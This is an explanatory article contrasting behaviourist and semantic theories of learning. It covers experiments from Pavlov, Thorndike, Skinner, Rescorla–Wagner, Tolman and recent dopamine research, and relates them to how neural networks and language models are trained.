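# Behaviourist and semantic theories of learning, in humans and in machines

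## What do the two theories say happens when something is learned?

Behaviourist and semantic theories of learning explain differently how experience changes what a creature does. Behaviourists hold that experience strengthens or weakens links between situations, responses and outcomes. Semantic theorists hold that a learner comes to represent something as being the case, and acts on that. The dispute began in psychology, over dogs, cats, rats and people, and now extends to neural networks, which are computer systems that also change with experience.

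Suppose a small child touches a hot stove, gets burned, and stays away from the stove from then on. Behaviourist theories explain this as conditioning. Heat makes the child pull back and cry without any training. Because the child saw the stove just before feeling the heat, the sight alone now produces some of the same fear. Pain also followed reaching out, so the child is less likely to reach out the next time they are near the stove. This explanation doesn't require the child to think anything about stoves. According to semantic theories, the child has learned that stoves are hot and that hot things hurt to touch, and stays away because of this belief. The belief may be false, for example when the stove is off.

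Both descriptions fit what a parent sees in the kitchen, but they predict different behaviour when the child is in front of an iron, for example, or hears that the stove is off.

### Pairing and consequence

The conditioning account holds that learning is the strengthening or weakening of links by pairing and consequence. The Russian physiologist Ivan Pavlov studied pairing in dogs. They salivated at meat powder without training, which makes the meat an unconditioned stimulus and the salivation an unconditioned response. Pavlov then presented a neutral stimulus, such as a bell, together with the meat. After enough pairings, the bell alone made the dogs salivate, so it had become a conditioned stimulus. Psychologists call this classical conditioning. As Eric Mandelbaum and Raphaël Millière explain in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Associationist Theories of Thought* (2025), it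 swaps one trigger for another and leaves the response unchanged, so some psychologists thought it too narrow to explain how animals come to do anything new.

Edward Thorndike, an American psychologist, added the role of consequences to the theory. He shut cats in "puzzle boxes" that opened when the cat lifted a lever, an act no cat performs by instinct, and watched them learn to get out. Under his Law of Effect (1911), a response that brings satisfaction becomes more likely in the same situation, and one that brings discomfort becomes less likely. The stronger the satisfaction or discomfort, the larger the change. Under his Law of Exercise, the link between a situation and a response grows stronger the more often the two have been paired. B. F. Skinner later centred the theory on reinforcement, a consequence that makes the behaviour before it more likely. If a hungry rat presses a lever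 while a light is on and food arrives, the rat becomes more likely to press the lever when it is next hungry and the light is on. This is called operant conditioning because the animal operates on its surroundings.

Skinner defined reinforcers by their effect on behaviour. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Behaviorism* notes, as a difficulty for this definition, that food sometimes leaves a hungry animal's rate of responding unchanged. In *From Behaviorism to Neobehaviorism*, the philosopher Suppes (1975) preferred to think of reinforcement as the delivery of information, and distinguished cases by how much information the learner gets. If a child gives a wrong answer to 7 + 5, for example, a teacher can supply the right answer, 12, or can say only that the answer was wrong and ask for another try. Children generally learn faster when the teacher gives the right answer.

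### Three things called behaviourism

People use "behaviourism" to mean either a rule about evidence or a theory of what happens in learning, and they often confuse both with associationism, which is a third idea.

The rule about evidence is the main theme of John B. Watson's manifesto, *Psychology as the Behaviorist Views it* (1913). Watson complained that when one laboratory failed to reproduce another's introspective findings, psychologists blamed the observer's training, whereas a physicist would have examined the apparatus. He wanted psychology to aim at predicting and controlling behaviour, and to use terms such as stimulus, response and habit but never "consciousness" or "mind". A milder form of the rule requires only that claims about minds rest on behavioural evidence. This is hardly controversial, and a psychologist can accept it while holding almost any view of how learning works.

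As a theory of mechanism, behaviourism claims that external stimuli, responses, learning histories and reinforcement are enough to explain what animals and people do. Gallistel (1998) writes in *Behaviourism, methodological and scientific* that Skinner's "radical" version assumed that organisms have no innate principles to guide learning, that a single general-purpose process does all of it, and that learning changes the relation between responses and the stimuli that control them.

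Associationism is older than behaviourism, with roots in John Locke and David Hume. An associationist can accept that the child has inner representations, such as an idea of the stove and an idea of pain, but holds that they are joined only by a link through which one idea brings up the other. Behaviourism, as a theory of mechanism, replaces these inner ideas with physical stimuli and visible responses. Both theories explain learning by links that pairing and consequence build up, so evidence against such links counts against both, while evidence that animals have inner representations counts only against behaviourism.

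Not all psychologists fit neatly into one camp. Edward Tolman argued in 1948 that rats form something like a map of a maze, and many later writers took the paper as a break with behaviourism. Delmore, in *Re-Charting Tolman's Cognitive Maps*, thinks they misread it, and that Tolman was continuing a dispute among behaviourists. Suppes kept stimuli and responses as the only data but allowed any amount of unobservable structure inside the learner, and called this position neobehaviourism.

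Suppes also gave a proof that is a reason to be cautious about inferring how a learner works from how well it performs. The learner in the proof consists of stimulus–response connections, some of them internal and hidden, and after each trial it is told only "correct" or "incorrect". After a correct verdict, each unconnected stimulus sampled on the trial has a fixed chance of becoming connected to the response that went with it. After an incorrect verdict, existing connections have a fixed chance of dissolving. Suppes showed that for any class of displays that a finite automaton (an abstract machine with a limited number of internal states) can recognise, some learner of this type will in the long run recognise it just as well. The learner and the automaton then match in behaviour, but they may work differently inside. A test of the rival accounts therefore has to examine how a learner changes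 when circumstances change, as well as how well it ends up performing.

### Associations and propositions

An association and a proposition can join the same two ideas, so the difference between them is easy to miss. Mandelbaum and Millière use the example of toucans. Someone who associates green with toucans tends to think of one when thinking of the other, and the association is nothing more than that tendency. It is a causal fact about the person's mind, so it cannot be true or false of toucans. Someone who thinks that a particular toucan is green attributes a colour to the bird, and may be wrong.

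*Propositional Models of Evaluative Conditioning* (De Houwer, 2018) builds a theory on this difference. Evaluative conditioning is the change in how much people like something after seeing it paired with something pleasant or unpleasant. De Houwer argues that the same pairing of A with B can lead a person to conclude that A causes B, that A predicts B, or only that they occur together. A single link between A and B can't distinguish these conclusions. The distinction matters to the burned child, because a stove that causes burns calls for more care than a kitchen clock that happened to be ticking at the time. And because propositions are true or false, a learner can derive new ones from them.

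The meaning-based, or semantic, account is a family of theories which hold that learning is the forming and revising of representations of the world that can be true or false. Tolman's maps are not sentences, but they can show the food in the wrong place. David Ausubel, who wrote about classroom learning, built a theory of teaching around "meaningful" verbal learning. According to SUNY Cortland's *David P Ausubel*, he held that meaning belongs to consciousness and not to behaviour. In *The propositional nature of human associative learning* (2009), Mitchell, De Houwer and Lovibond went further than Tolman or Ausubel on conditioning, arguing that even what psychologists call associative learning in humans depends on high-level reasoning that produces propositions.

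The differences among semantic theories matter a great deal when the learner is a machine. If meaning requires consciousness, as Ausubel thought, no experiment on behaviour will show whether a network has learned what a word means. De Houwer defines a proposition by the information it carries, and treats the awareness that usually goes with forming one as a separate assumption. By that definition, a network of associations could be a propositional learner if it encoded statements that can be true or false. De Houwer thought in 2018 that no associative network came close to reproducing the effects of relational information, but he wrote that before nearly all of today's language models existed.

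### Four tests

According to the Law of Exercise, the more often two things are paired, the stronger the link between them. On the meaning-based account, a parent who says "the stove is hot" can teach the child much of what a burn would have taught. Fast learning alone is weak evidence for the meaning-based account, because one bout of food poisoning can put a person off a dish, and associationists count that as conditioning too. Better evidence comes from cases in which the learner has only heard or read about a pairing and never experienced it.

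The next test is how far learning spreads, and to what. Conditioning theorists usually explain the spread by similarity. In the psychologist John Pearce's 1987 theory, a response carries over from one combination of stimuli to another in proportion to how similar they are. A child conditioned by a burn from a stove might shy away from a washing machine, which is also a big white box, and reach happily for an iron. A child who has learned that hot things burn should avoid the iron but not the washing machine. However, ideas that often occur together also become linked, and fear could spread through those links. Doctor and nurse are both close in meaning and associated, so fear could spread from one to the other through either connection. Horse and zebra are close in meaning, but people do not seem to associate them directly, so spread from horse to zebra is better evidence that learning spreads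 by meaning.

The two theories disagree about whether new information can change behaviour at once. In associationist theory, only two procedures undo a link. In extinction, the conditioned stimulus keeps appearing without the stimulus it was paired with. In counterconditioning, something the learner likes keeps appearing with something unpleasant, or the reverse. Argument has no effect, as Locke had already noted in *An Essay Concerning Human Understanding*. Mandelbaum and Millière describe a diner who eats lutefisk, vomits, and then learns that someone had poisoned it. The diner knows that the fish was not to blame but still finds the smell revolting. If the child's fear of the stove is like that, it will fade only over many harmless encounters. If the fear rests on a belief, it should end as soon as a parent unplugs the stove and explains what that means, so long as the child believes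 the parent. An adult who knows the stove is cold but still flinches has perhaps learned in both ways.

The last test is whether someone can combine what they have learned with other knowledge to reach new conclusions. A child who knows that stoves heat things, and is told that a pan has been standing on the stove, can work out that the pan is hot without having touched a pan or seen anyone burned by one. Associations also lead from one thought to another, but not through logic. In another of Mandelbaum and Millière's examples, someone goes from "this coffee shop is cold" to "Russia should annex Idaho" only because they associate Idaho with cold. The conclusion has to be new because, after someone has drawn the same inference hundreds of times, its premises and conclusion can become associated, and an observer will mistake the habit for reasoning.

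### How machines learn

A neural network consists of many simple units joined by connections. Each connection has a weight, a number that sets how strongly activity in one unit raises the activity of the next, or lowers it if the number is negative. The weights and the way the units connect determine what the network does with an input, and training changes the weights. This structure resembles the one associationism describes, but it doesn't settle whether the network as a whole works by association or by rules. Mandelbaum and Millière note that such a network can also run a classical program, with symbols and rules, and that many who believe the mind works by rules also believe the brain is an associative network.

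The usual method of training is gradient descent. Engineers choose a loss, L, a number that measures how wrong the network's outputs are. For each weight w, the computer calculates how fast the loss would rise if w went up slightly, and then moves w a small step in the opposite direction:

w ← w − η · ∂L/∂w

∂L/∂w is the slope of the loss with respect to that weight, and η sets the size of the step. One step changes very little, but training repeats it over a very large number of examples.

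A language model is a neural network that takes in text and gives a probability to every word or part of a word that could come next. Pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, uses gradient descent to improve these predictions. Suppose the training text reads "the child touched the stove and burned her hand", and the model is predicting what follows "her". The loss is −log p(hand), where p(hand) is the probability the model gave to "hand", the actual next word. The loss is about 0.7 if that probability is 0.5, and about 4.6 if it is 0.01. The gradient descent step that follows makes "hand" somewhat more likely in that context.

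Fine-tuning is further training of a pretrained model on chosen examples, often questions paired with good answers. IBM gives the example of a model that may already "know" the answer to a medical question, and learns during fine-tuning to put the most important information first and to flag uncertainty.

In reinforcement learning, the model produces an output, a person or a program gives it a score, called the reward, and training changes the weights so that outputs with higher scores become more likely. Nobody has to supply a correct answer. The method draws openly on behaviourism, and Harvard Gazette's *Pivotal role of reinforcement learning in modern large language models* begins the method's history with Skinner and operant conditioning. Suppes's two ways of correcting a sum match the two kinds of training fairly well, since fine-tuning on answers gives the learner the correct answer,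 12, while reinforcement learning gives it only the mark.

Pretraining, fine-tuning and reinforcement learning change a model's weights, but in-context learning does not. If a user writes that the stove in a story is unplugged and then asks whether a character may safely touch it, the model can take the plug into account because it computes its answer from everything in its current input. Once that text is gone, the model no longer has the information unless other software saves it and feeds it back in. *How models are made*, a set of UT Austin lecture slides, lists as a common misunderstanding the idea that a good prompt teaches a model something it will remember in the next session. A language model can therefore learn in two different ways, and the four tests may give different results for each. It may use a new fact at once when the fact is in its input, but need many examples before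 training puts the same fact into its weights.

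## How does conditioning work, and what does it explain?

Thorndike timed hungry cats as they escaped from puzzle boxes to reach food outside. One cat took 160 seconds to get out the first time, then 30, 90 and 60. On the last four of its 24 trials it needed between 6 and 8 seconds. A cat that worked out how the box opened should stop fumbling at once, so the slow and uneven improvement suggests that success gradually strengthened one movement and weakened the others. In the easiest boxes, though, a single success was sometimes enough for a cat to learn the movement.

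Thorndike also built a box that he opened whenever the cat licked itself. Licking had no mechanical effect on the door, but the cats came to lick themselves as soon as they were inside. Over time the lick shrank to a quick turn of the head with the tongue out, and Thorndike admitted he did not know why.

The Law of Effect, as quoted in Appalachian State University's *Thorndike's Law of Effect*, describes a response being connected "with the situation", so the link runs from the inside of the box to the cat's movement. Food strengthens this link but is not part of it, so the cat can claw at the loop without expecting food or anything else.

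### Schedules of reinforcement

Skinner changed what psychologists measured by recording how fast his animals responded, which he could do because they stayed in the box and could respond as often as they liked. A schedule of reinforcement is the rule that determines which responses produce food. On a ratio schedule, food comes after a certain number of responses. On an interval schedule, it comes for the first response after a certain time has passed. The number or time can be fixed or vary around an average.

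Animals usually respond faster on ratio schedules than on interval schedules. One explanation is that interval schedules reward waiting, because the longer a rat pauses, the more likely its next press is to be rewarded. *A re-examination of responding on ratio and regulated-probability interval schedules* describes a test of this idea with four rats, using a modified interval schedule that removes the advantage of waiting. As the explanation predicts, the rats pressed a lever about as fast on the modified schedule as on a ratio schedule, and more slowly on an ordinary interval schedule. But in an earlier experiment, rats pulled a chain faster on the ratio schedule than on the modified one, so the advantage of waiting probably explains only part of the difference.

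Schedules also affect how long a response continues after the food stops. Animals that got food for only some of their responses generally keep going longer than animals that got food every time. Similarly, someone who loses a coin in a vending machine soon gives up, while a gambler keeps putting coins in a slot machine through a long losing run. The simplest reading of the Law of Effect predicts the opposite, since the animal with more rewards should have the stronger link. The usual explanation is that an animal used to going unrewarded has little sign that anything has changed.

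The most exact regularity came from giving animals a choice. In 1961 Herrnstein, in *Relative and Absolute Strength of Response as a Function of Frequency*, reported on three hungry pigeons that could peck either of two keys. Each key paid out grain on its own variable-interval schedule. Herrnstein changed how the food was divided between the keys but kept the total at one payment every 1.5 minutes on average. When one key paid every 1.8 minutes and the other every 9, for example, the better key supplied five-sixths of the food. At every division he tried, the pigeons' share of pecks on a key came within about 8% of that key's share of the food. This is the matching law:

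B₁ / (B₁ + B₂) = R₁ / (R₁ + R₂)

B₁ and B₂ are the numbers of responses to the two options, and R₁ and R₂ are the numbers of rewards the animal gets from them.

The close match depended on a 1.5-second delay after each switch between keys, during which no peck could earn food. Without this delay, two pigeons that got about 66% of their food from one key made only 50% and 56% of their pecks on that key. Herrnstein attributed this to food sometimes arriving just after a switch, which reinforced switching and evened out the pecks.

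Later researchers allowed for such departures with a more general equation:

log(B₁/B₂) = a · log(R₁/R₂) + log b

Here a measures how sensitive the animal is to the difference in reward, and b is any bias towards one option. *Within-Session Matching Analyses to Quantify the Effects of Individualized Preferred Interactions* puts the typical value of a in animals at about 0.8. With that value and no bias, a key that supplies five-sixths of the food gets about 78% of the pecks, instead of the 83% that perfect matching requires. According to *The active time model of concurrent choice*, the equation also fits the way wild pied wagtails divide their foraging.

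Matching is good evidence that behaviour follows reward closely, but weaker evidence about what goes on inside the pigeon. On a variable-interval schedule, food that has become available waits until the animal collects it, so the pigeon gets more food if it occasionally checks the poorer key. *Matching Behavior as a Tradeoff Between Reward Maximization and Demands* notes that matching is then the best strategy or close to it, so a pigeon that could calculate would behave in much the same way.

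People are less regular. *Human free-operant performance varies with a concurrent task* notes that college students respond erratically in such experiments and adjust little when the schedule changes. Their responding followed the schedule more closely when they did a second task at the same time. The second task may have kept them from thinking about the schedule, though it may also have been a competing source of reinforcement.

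Explaining behaviour by the strengthening of responses can be circular. If the only evidence that a response is strong is that the animal makes it often, its strength can't explain why the animal makes it often. De Haan and Simon (2024) make this objection in *Reconceptualizing the Interaction of Behavior and Environment* and note that Skinner preferred to speak of the probability of a response. They also discuss an attempt to treat strength as a hidden factor behind several measures of behaviour, such as rate and persistence. In that model the overall response rate tracked the hidden factor perfectly, so the factor added nothing. To explain anything, the theory needs a rule that specifies in advance how much an experience will change behaviour.

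### Why pairing is not enough

A cue and an outcome do not become linked just because they occur close together in time, though early theorists assumed they did. Rescorla, an American psychologist, showed this by giving animals shocks at the same rate whether or not a cue was present. The cue and the shock still often occurred together, but the cue did not help predict when a shock would come, so the animals did not freeze when it came on, as Qian, Burrell and colleagues (2025) recount in *Prospective contingency explains behavior and dopamine signals during associative learning*.

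Leon Kamin's blocking experiment, which he did with rats in the 1960s, makes the same point with only a few steps:

1. The rats hear a noise followed by a shock, over and over, until the noise alone frightens them.
2. A light now comes on together with the noise, and the shock follows as before.
3. Kamin presents the light alone and measures fear by how far the rats stop pressing a lever for food.

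Rats that skip the first step learn to fear the light, but rats that already fear the noise learn little or nothing about the light, even though the shock has followed it equally often for both groups. The earlier learning has blocked the new learning. Dudhabhate and Costa (2026) add in *A brief history of dopamine prediction errors* that learning about the new cue resumes if the experimenter changes the amount or the sensory qualities of the outcome at the second step. Animals seem to learn when an outcome differs from what they predicted. A person could get the same result by reasoning that the noise already accounts for the shock, but psychologists soon found an explanation that doesn't require the animal to reason.

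Blocking may be less dependable than textbooks suggest. Maes and colleagues reported 15 failures to reproduce it. In *Strawman argument characterises critique of Kamin blocking effect*, Seraganian (2022) replies that their choice of cues, repeated testing and reliance on a single control group may have hidden the effect. That could well be right, but if these choices can make blocking disappear, it depends on more than whether the outcome was already predicted.

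### The Rescorla–Wagner rule

In 1972 Rescorla and Allan Wagner turned the idea of surprise into an equation, which applies to each cue present on a trial:

ΔV = αβ(λ − ΣV)

- V is the cue's associative strength, or how strongly it predicts the outcome, and ΔV is the change in V on this trial.
- α is the salience of the cue, such as the loudness of a tone, and β is the salience of the outcome. Together they set the speed of learning.
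- λ is the greatest strength the outcome can support. It is zero on trials when the outcome doesn't come.
- ΣV is the sum of the strengths of all the cues present.

The part in brackets is the prediction error. Earlier equations compared the outcome with the prediction from each cue separately, as Fixman, Abati and colleagues (2026) explain in *PALMS*. Rescorla and Wagner compared the outcome with the prediction from all the cues together, and this change is enough to produce blocking.

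If αβ is 0.3, λ is 1 and cue A starts at zero, the error on the first trial is 1, so A gains 0.3. On the second trial the error is 0.7, so A gains 0.21 and reaches 0.51. Each trial removes 30% of the remaining error, so after ten trials A is 1 − 0.7¹⁰, or about 0.97.

Cue B now appears together with A. Only 0.028 of the outcome is still unpredicted, and the two cues share it equally, so B ends near 0.014 however long training goes on. If A and B appear together from the start, each gains 0.3 on the first trial and 0.12 on the second, and each ends at 0.5. If each cue had its own error, as in the older equations, B would climb to 0.97 in ten trials just as A did, and blocking would not occur.

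The rule also predicts that cues can lose strength even when reward follows them every time. If A and B are trained separately until each is close to 1, and then presented together with the usual reward, the animal predicts about 2 and gets 1. The error is about −1, so both cues weaken. *A Unifying Probabilistic View of Associative Learning* describes an experiment in which Rescorla found this loss. This result supports the rule better than blocking does, because Rescorla and Wagner built the rule with blocking in mind, whereas few people would have expected a reward to weaken a response.

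The rule also has known failures. An animal that has often met a cue with no consequence is slower to learn about it later, but those trials change nothing in the equation, because the animal expects no consequence and gets none. Some theorists fix this by letting attention to a cue change with experience. Nicholas Mackintosh proposed that animals attend most to cues that predict consequences well, while John Pearce and Geoffrey Hall held that they attend most to cues whose consequences are uncertain. Fixman and colleagues note that experiments support both views.

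The Rescorla–Wagner rule also fails to predict some results on blocking itself. *The fate of redundant cues* reports experiments that compared two cues, X and Y. X always appeared with cue A and was followed by reward, but A was also followed by reward when it appeared alone. Y was followed by reward when it appeared with one partner but not with another. By the rule, X should end with almost no strength and Y with some, but the animals responded more to X. They had apparently learned something about X, the blocked cue, which the rule doesn't allow for.

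### Predictions over time

The Rescorla–Wagner rule treats a trial as a single moment, so it can't explain why a dog salivates just before the food is due, or how a light that has preceded a tone but never food can come to produce salivation. In the 1980s the computer scientists Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto extended the rule to deal with time and called the result temporal-difference learning.

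The learner now passes through a series of states, such as "tone on" or "one second after the tone". Each state has a value, V(s), which estimates all the reward still to come, with distant rewards counting for less. At each step the learner computes an error:

δ = r + γV(s′) − V(s)

V(s) is the value of the state the learner was in, r is any reward it has just received, and V(s′) is the value of the state it has moved to. γ is a number between 0 and 1 that reduces the weight of later rewards. The learner changes V(s) by a fraction of δ. It can detect a wrong prediction before the food arrives, because moving to a better or worse state than it expected is already an error.

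Suppose that a light comes on, then a tone, and then food worth 1, with γ at 0.9 and a learning fraction of 0.3. On the first run the food is unexpected, so the tone's value rises to 0.3, while the light's value stays at 0. On the second run the light is followed by a tone now worth 0.3, so the error at the tone is 0.9 × 0.3, or 0.27, and the light's value rises to 0.08. Over many runs the tone's value approaches 1 and the light's approaches 0.9. By then the food causes no error, and the error occurs when the light comes on, because nothing predicts when the light will appear.

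Dudhabhate and Costa note that programmers also used temporal-difference learning to train computers to play backgammon and chess at master level, and the same kind of error correction is used to train neural networks.

### Dopamine

In the 1990s, researchers found that the firing of dopamine neurons matched δ in this theory. Dopamine is a chemical that some neurons release to influence others, and researchers had already connected it with reward. Wolfram Schultz, Peter Dayan and Read Montague (1997) described dopamine neurons in the midbrains of macaque monkeys. Between 55% and 80% of the neurons fired faster after an unexpected reward or a cue that predicted a reward. They did not react to a reward the monkey fully expected, and they slowed down when an expected reward failed to come.

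In 2013, Steinberg and colleagues returned to Kamin's design to test whether dopamine causes learning, which a match between recordings and an equation doesn't show. They used light to activate rats' dopamine neurons when an already predicted reward would normally produce no error. The rats learned about the new cue, so the artificial error signal had undone the blocking.

More recent work has begun to identify the brain circuit involved. Mesa (2026), in *Reward-learning algorithm hardwired into dopamine circuit*, reports on mouse experiments from Naoshige Uchida's laboratory at Harvard. When the team stimulated a type of neuron in the striatum, a region deep in the brain, the dopamine neurons showed a burst of activity followed by a delayed drop. Because of the delay, the circuit roughly subtracts what has just happened from what is happening now, as the equation requires. The same pattern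 appeared in untrained mice.

But the most serious recent challenge concerns how fast animals learn. Burke, Taylor and colleagues (2026), in *Duration between rewards controls the rate of behavioral and dopaminergic learning*, taught thirsty mice that a short tone predicted sugar water. Some mice had about 60 seconds between trials and others had 600. The first group needed 94 trials on average before they began to lick when they heard the tone, and the second needed 8.8. The total training time was about the same, so the first group learned no sooner despite having ten times as many pairings. The dopamine response to the tone appeared after 36 trials in the first group and 3.6 in the second. The team found similar scaling when they used shocks.

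This is hard to explain with any theory in which each pairing strengthens the association by a fixed fraction of the error. The equations can fit the result if the learning rate grows with the time between rewards, but nothing in them explains why it should. Burke and colleagues prefer a model in which a reward prompts the animal to look back and learn which cues came before it.

Qian and colleagues, also from Uchida's laboratory, had earlier found evidence against this kind of backward-looking model. Their mice learned that water followed an odour 75% of the time. When some mice were then given extra water between trials without warning, they licked less at the odour and their dopamine response to it shrank, although water still followed it as often as before. Other mice got the same extra water, but a second odour signalled it, and they kept licking at the first odour as much as before.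 Temporal-difference learning can explain the difference. If water may arrive unannounced at any time, the time between trials becomes more valuable, so the odour signals a smaller improvement.

The explanation works only if the model gives suitable values to the gaps, and theorists have a lot of freedom in choosing the states. However, when Qian and colleagues trained neural networks by temporal-difference learning, the networks developed similar states without anyone designing them. On present evidence, a prediction error of some kind drives much of this learning. The standard equations do not explain how fast the learning happens. Dudhabhate and Costa also list experiments in which dopamine supports learning without reward, which is a problem for the idea that dopamine signals only errors about reward.

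### Extinction and renewal

If the tone keeps sounding and no food follows, the dog gradually stops salivating. The Rescorla–Wagner rule seems to explain this. Without food, λ is zero, so the error is negative and the tone's associative strength falls. If that strength starts at 0.97 and falls by 30% on each trial, it is below 0.03 after ten trials.

The learning survives even after the tone is repeatedly presented without food. The psychologists Mark Bouton and Charles Peck gave rats 40 pairings of a tone with food in one chamber. Some of the rats then heard the tone 28 times without food in a chamber that looked or smelled different. When these rats returned to the first chamber, their response to the tone recovered without any new food. *SSCC TD* uses the experiment as a standard case of this effect, which is called renewal. Simple unlearning can't produce renewal, because it would leave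 the tone with the same strength, close to zero, in every chamber.

Extinguished responses can also return without a return to the original room, when the animal trains in one room, goes through extinction in a second and meets the cue in a third. This renewal is weaker, and sometimes absent, if training and extinction take place in the same room and only the test is elsewhere. Renewal also occurs in operant behaviour. *Context, attention, and the switch between habit and goal-direction in behavior* concludes from many such studies that extinction teaches an animal to hold back a response in a particular place and leaves the original learning intact.

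Many psychologists thought this refuted the Rescorla–Wagner rule. Paskewitz, Stoddard and Jones (2022), in *Explaining the Return of Fear with Revised Rescorla-Wagner Models*, show that it refutes only versions in which the animal ignores its surroundings. Suppose the extinction room is also a cue, with a starting strength of 0, and a tone with a strength of 1 sounds there without the shock that used to follow it. The error is −1. If both cues change at a rate of 0.3, the tone falls to 0.7 and the room to −0.3 after one trial. With more trials, they settle at 0.5 and −0.5. The room has become a safety signal whose negative strength cancels the tone's positive strength, so the animal shows no fear there. In a room with no history, the tone still has a strength of 0.5, so half the fear comes back.

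One experiment shows that even this is too simple. Researchers extinguished fear of two cues, each in its own room, and then swapped the rooms for some of the animals. Both rooms should have been equally good safety signals, but the animals whose rooms were swapped were more afraid. Each room apparently affected what its own cue meant to the animal. Paskewitz and colleagues can reproduce this result while keeping the rule by adding a separate cue for each combination of tone and room, but this makes the rule more complicated than Rescorla and Wagner's original.

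### Exposure therapy

Exposure therapy applies extinction to human fears. A person with a spider phobia encounters spiders repeatedly, without harm, until the fear fades. According to *Extinction context is learned by pigeons, not given by the environment*, most researchers accept extinction learning as the reason the treatment works. Paskewitz and colleagues write that exposure therapy can reduce fear in many mental disorders, though the relief is often partial or temporary. Fear can return in the following months, or when the patient encounters a spider outside the therapist's office.

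Conditioning theory explains these relapses as well as the successes. It also suggests that exposure may work better in a setting similar to the one where the fear began, since renewal is weakest when extinction happens there. Anything that makes the consulting room itself feel safe may interfere, because the patient then learns that the room is safe and unlearns less of the fear of spiders.

Many people with a spider phobia know that the spider in front of them can't hurt them. Their fear still takes repeated encounters to fade, and a change of surroundings can bring it back, as also happens in rats and pigeons. Conditioning theory works best for this kind of learning, where behaviour changes gradually, in response to particular cues, and without the learner deciding to change.

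## What do animals and people learn that conditioning does not explain?

Clark Hull, Tolman's main opponent in the 1940s, thought that a rat runs a maze by performing a series of habits. Like Thorndike, he thought a habit was a link from a stimulus to a response. He held that the link grows stronger when the response reduces a need such as hunger. If this stimulus–response (S–R) theory is right, a rat that never gets a reward learns nothing. Associationists who accept links between inner representations don't have to accept that conclusion, and *Neural Substrates of Incidental Associations and Mediated Learning* notes that most current theories of Pavlovian conditioning allow such links. Many of the experiments that made conditioning look inadequate are evidence only against Hull's version of it.

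### Learning a maze without food

In 1930 Tolman and Charles Honzik put hungry rats through a maze of 14 T-shaped junctions once a day. One group always found food in the last box, and another never did. A third group found food there only from day 11. By Hull's reasoning, the third group should have started learning on day 11 and improved as gradually as the first group had. But on day 12 they did as well as the rats that had eaten there every day, according to Macmillan's *Latent learning of a maze*. Ormrod (2008), in *Studying Cognitive Phenomena with Behaviorist Techniques*, adds that they then did better than those rats. The third group seem to have learned the maze during the ten days without food and used this knowledge once they had a reason to. Psychologists call this latent learning.

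The rats may have had some reward during the ten days. Those that never found food also made somewhat fewer wrong turns over time, and *Tell me why* treats getting out of the maze as a small reward. An S–R theorist can therefore say that weak habits had already formed and that food made the rats act on them. Hull later changed his theory so that the size of a reward affects how vigorously an animal performs a habit rather than how strong the habit becomes. *Behaviorism, latent learning, and cognitive maps* (Jensen, 2006) reviewed 48 introductory textbooks and counted as an error the claim that behavioural theories could not explain latent learning.

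How much the animals learn also depends on how they explore. Menezes, Zeng and Cheng (2026), in *Accounting for sensitivity of latent learning to behavioral statistics with successor representations*, describe an experiment by Karn and Munn in which some rats explored until they reached the empty food box. Others explored for as long, but the experimenters took them out from wherever they were. When the experimenters added food, the first group learned fastest, followed by the second and then by rats that had not explored.

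Menezes and colleagues reproduced this pattern with a successor representation. This is a table that lists, for each place, how often the learner can expect to visit every other place afterwards, with later visits counting for less. The learner fills in the table by temporal-difference learning, but the errors it corrects are about places instead of rewards, so it needs no food. Leaving out the choice of action, the value of a place s is then:

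V(s) = Σ M(s, s′) · R(s′)

M(s, s′) is the table's entry for visits to s′ from s, R(s′) is the reward at s′, and the sum runs over all places. Suppose the entry for the food box is 0.4 from the start of the maze and 0.8 from the last junction. When the rat first finds food worth 5 in the box, the start becomes worth 2 and the junction 4, without another run. Latent learning is a problem for the view that reward builds every link, but it doesn't show that rats form propositions, because the table contains only links between places.

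### Maps and shortcuts

Tolman thought rats learned more than a list of which place follows which. In 1946 he, Ritchie and Kalish taught rats to reach food by a path with several right-angled turns. They then blocked the path and opened 18 new ones that fanned out from the same platform. A rat with only stimulus–response habits should take a path close to the blocked one, because the paths nearest it look most like it. Of the 53 rats whose choices the team reported, 19 took the path that led almost straight to where the food had been, and no more than 9 took any other path.

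This result became the textbook proof that rats have a map in their heads, but it has replicated poorly. Duvelle and Grieves (2026), in *Tolman's Sunburst Maze 80 Years on*, reviewed 13 published studies containing 47 experiments and found that animals took the shortcut more often than chance in only 17% of the experiments. In 32%, they preferred paths next to the old route, as S–R theory predicts. The original rats also explored several paths and took three and a half minutes on average to choose one, which doesn't look like using a map.

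People do no better in a virtual version of the maze. In *Failure to demonstrate short-cutting in a replication and extension* (Wilson and Wilson, 2018), volunteers did not pick the most direct corridor unless there was a distinctive cue near the goal. Yet groups that missed the shortcut could point towards the goal as well as the group that took it most often. An animal may therefore know where the food was and still choose another path, so failures in this maze are weak evidence against cognitive maps. Duvelle and Grieves still accept that animals have them, because of other experiments and brain recordings.

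Rats can learn both places and movements. *Place vs. Response Learning* (Goodman, 2021) describes a plus-shaped maze that rats entered sometimes from the north and sometimes from the south. For some rats the food was always in the same arm, so they had to learn a place. Others had to make the same turn whichever end they started from. Tolman's rats learned the place much faster, but later laboratories found that either kind of learning can dominate, depending on how long the training lasts and what the rats can see from the maze. The two kinds depend on different parts of the brain, the hippocampus for places and the dorsolateral striatum for turns.

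Goodman also notes that Tolman described a rat's knowledge of its surroundings as associations between stimuli, so even Tolman's theory is partly associationist. A map goes beyond association if it represents distance and direction, because a rat can't work out which way to run from a link that only brings the food box to mind. The shortcut experiment was meant to show that rats have such a map.

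Blocking offers another way to test whether learners have a map. If landmarks are cues that compete to predict where a goal is, a landmark the learner already knows should block learning about a new one, whereas a learner with a map should simply add the new landmark to it. Deery and Commins (2025), in *Equidistant Landmarks Fail to Produce the Blocking Effect in Spatial Learning*, asked 60 people to find a hidden target in a virtual pool. One group had eight trials with a bright light as the only landmark, then eight with the light and a green square. With only the square present, they spent 54% of their time in the correct quarter of the pool, against 59% and 46% in two control groups that had not trained with the light alone. These differences were no larger than chance would produce, so the light had not blocked the square. An earlier study by Hamilton and Sutherland did find blocking,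 with more landmarks and more training, so the evidence for a map is mixed here too.

### Sensory preconditioning

A cue can come to signal food even though food has never followed it. *Orbitofrontal neurons signal sensory associations underlying model-based inference* reports an experiment in which 21 rats first heard sound A followed by sound B, and sound C followed by sound D, with no food. They then learned that food followed B but not D. When they later heard A and C, they went to the food cup more during A. The difference was modest, and chance alone would produce one as large about 4% of the time. But similar experiments have worked in people, according to *Interactions between human orbitofrontal cortex and hippocampus support model-based inference*, and in adult flies and bees, according to *Cognitive limits of larval Drosophila*.

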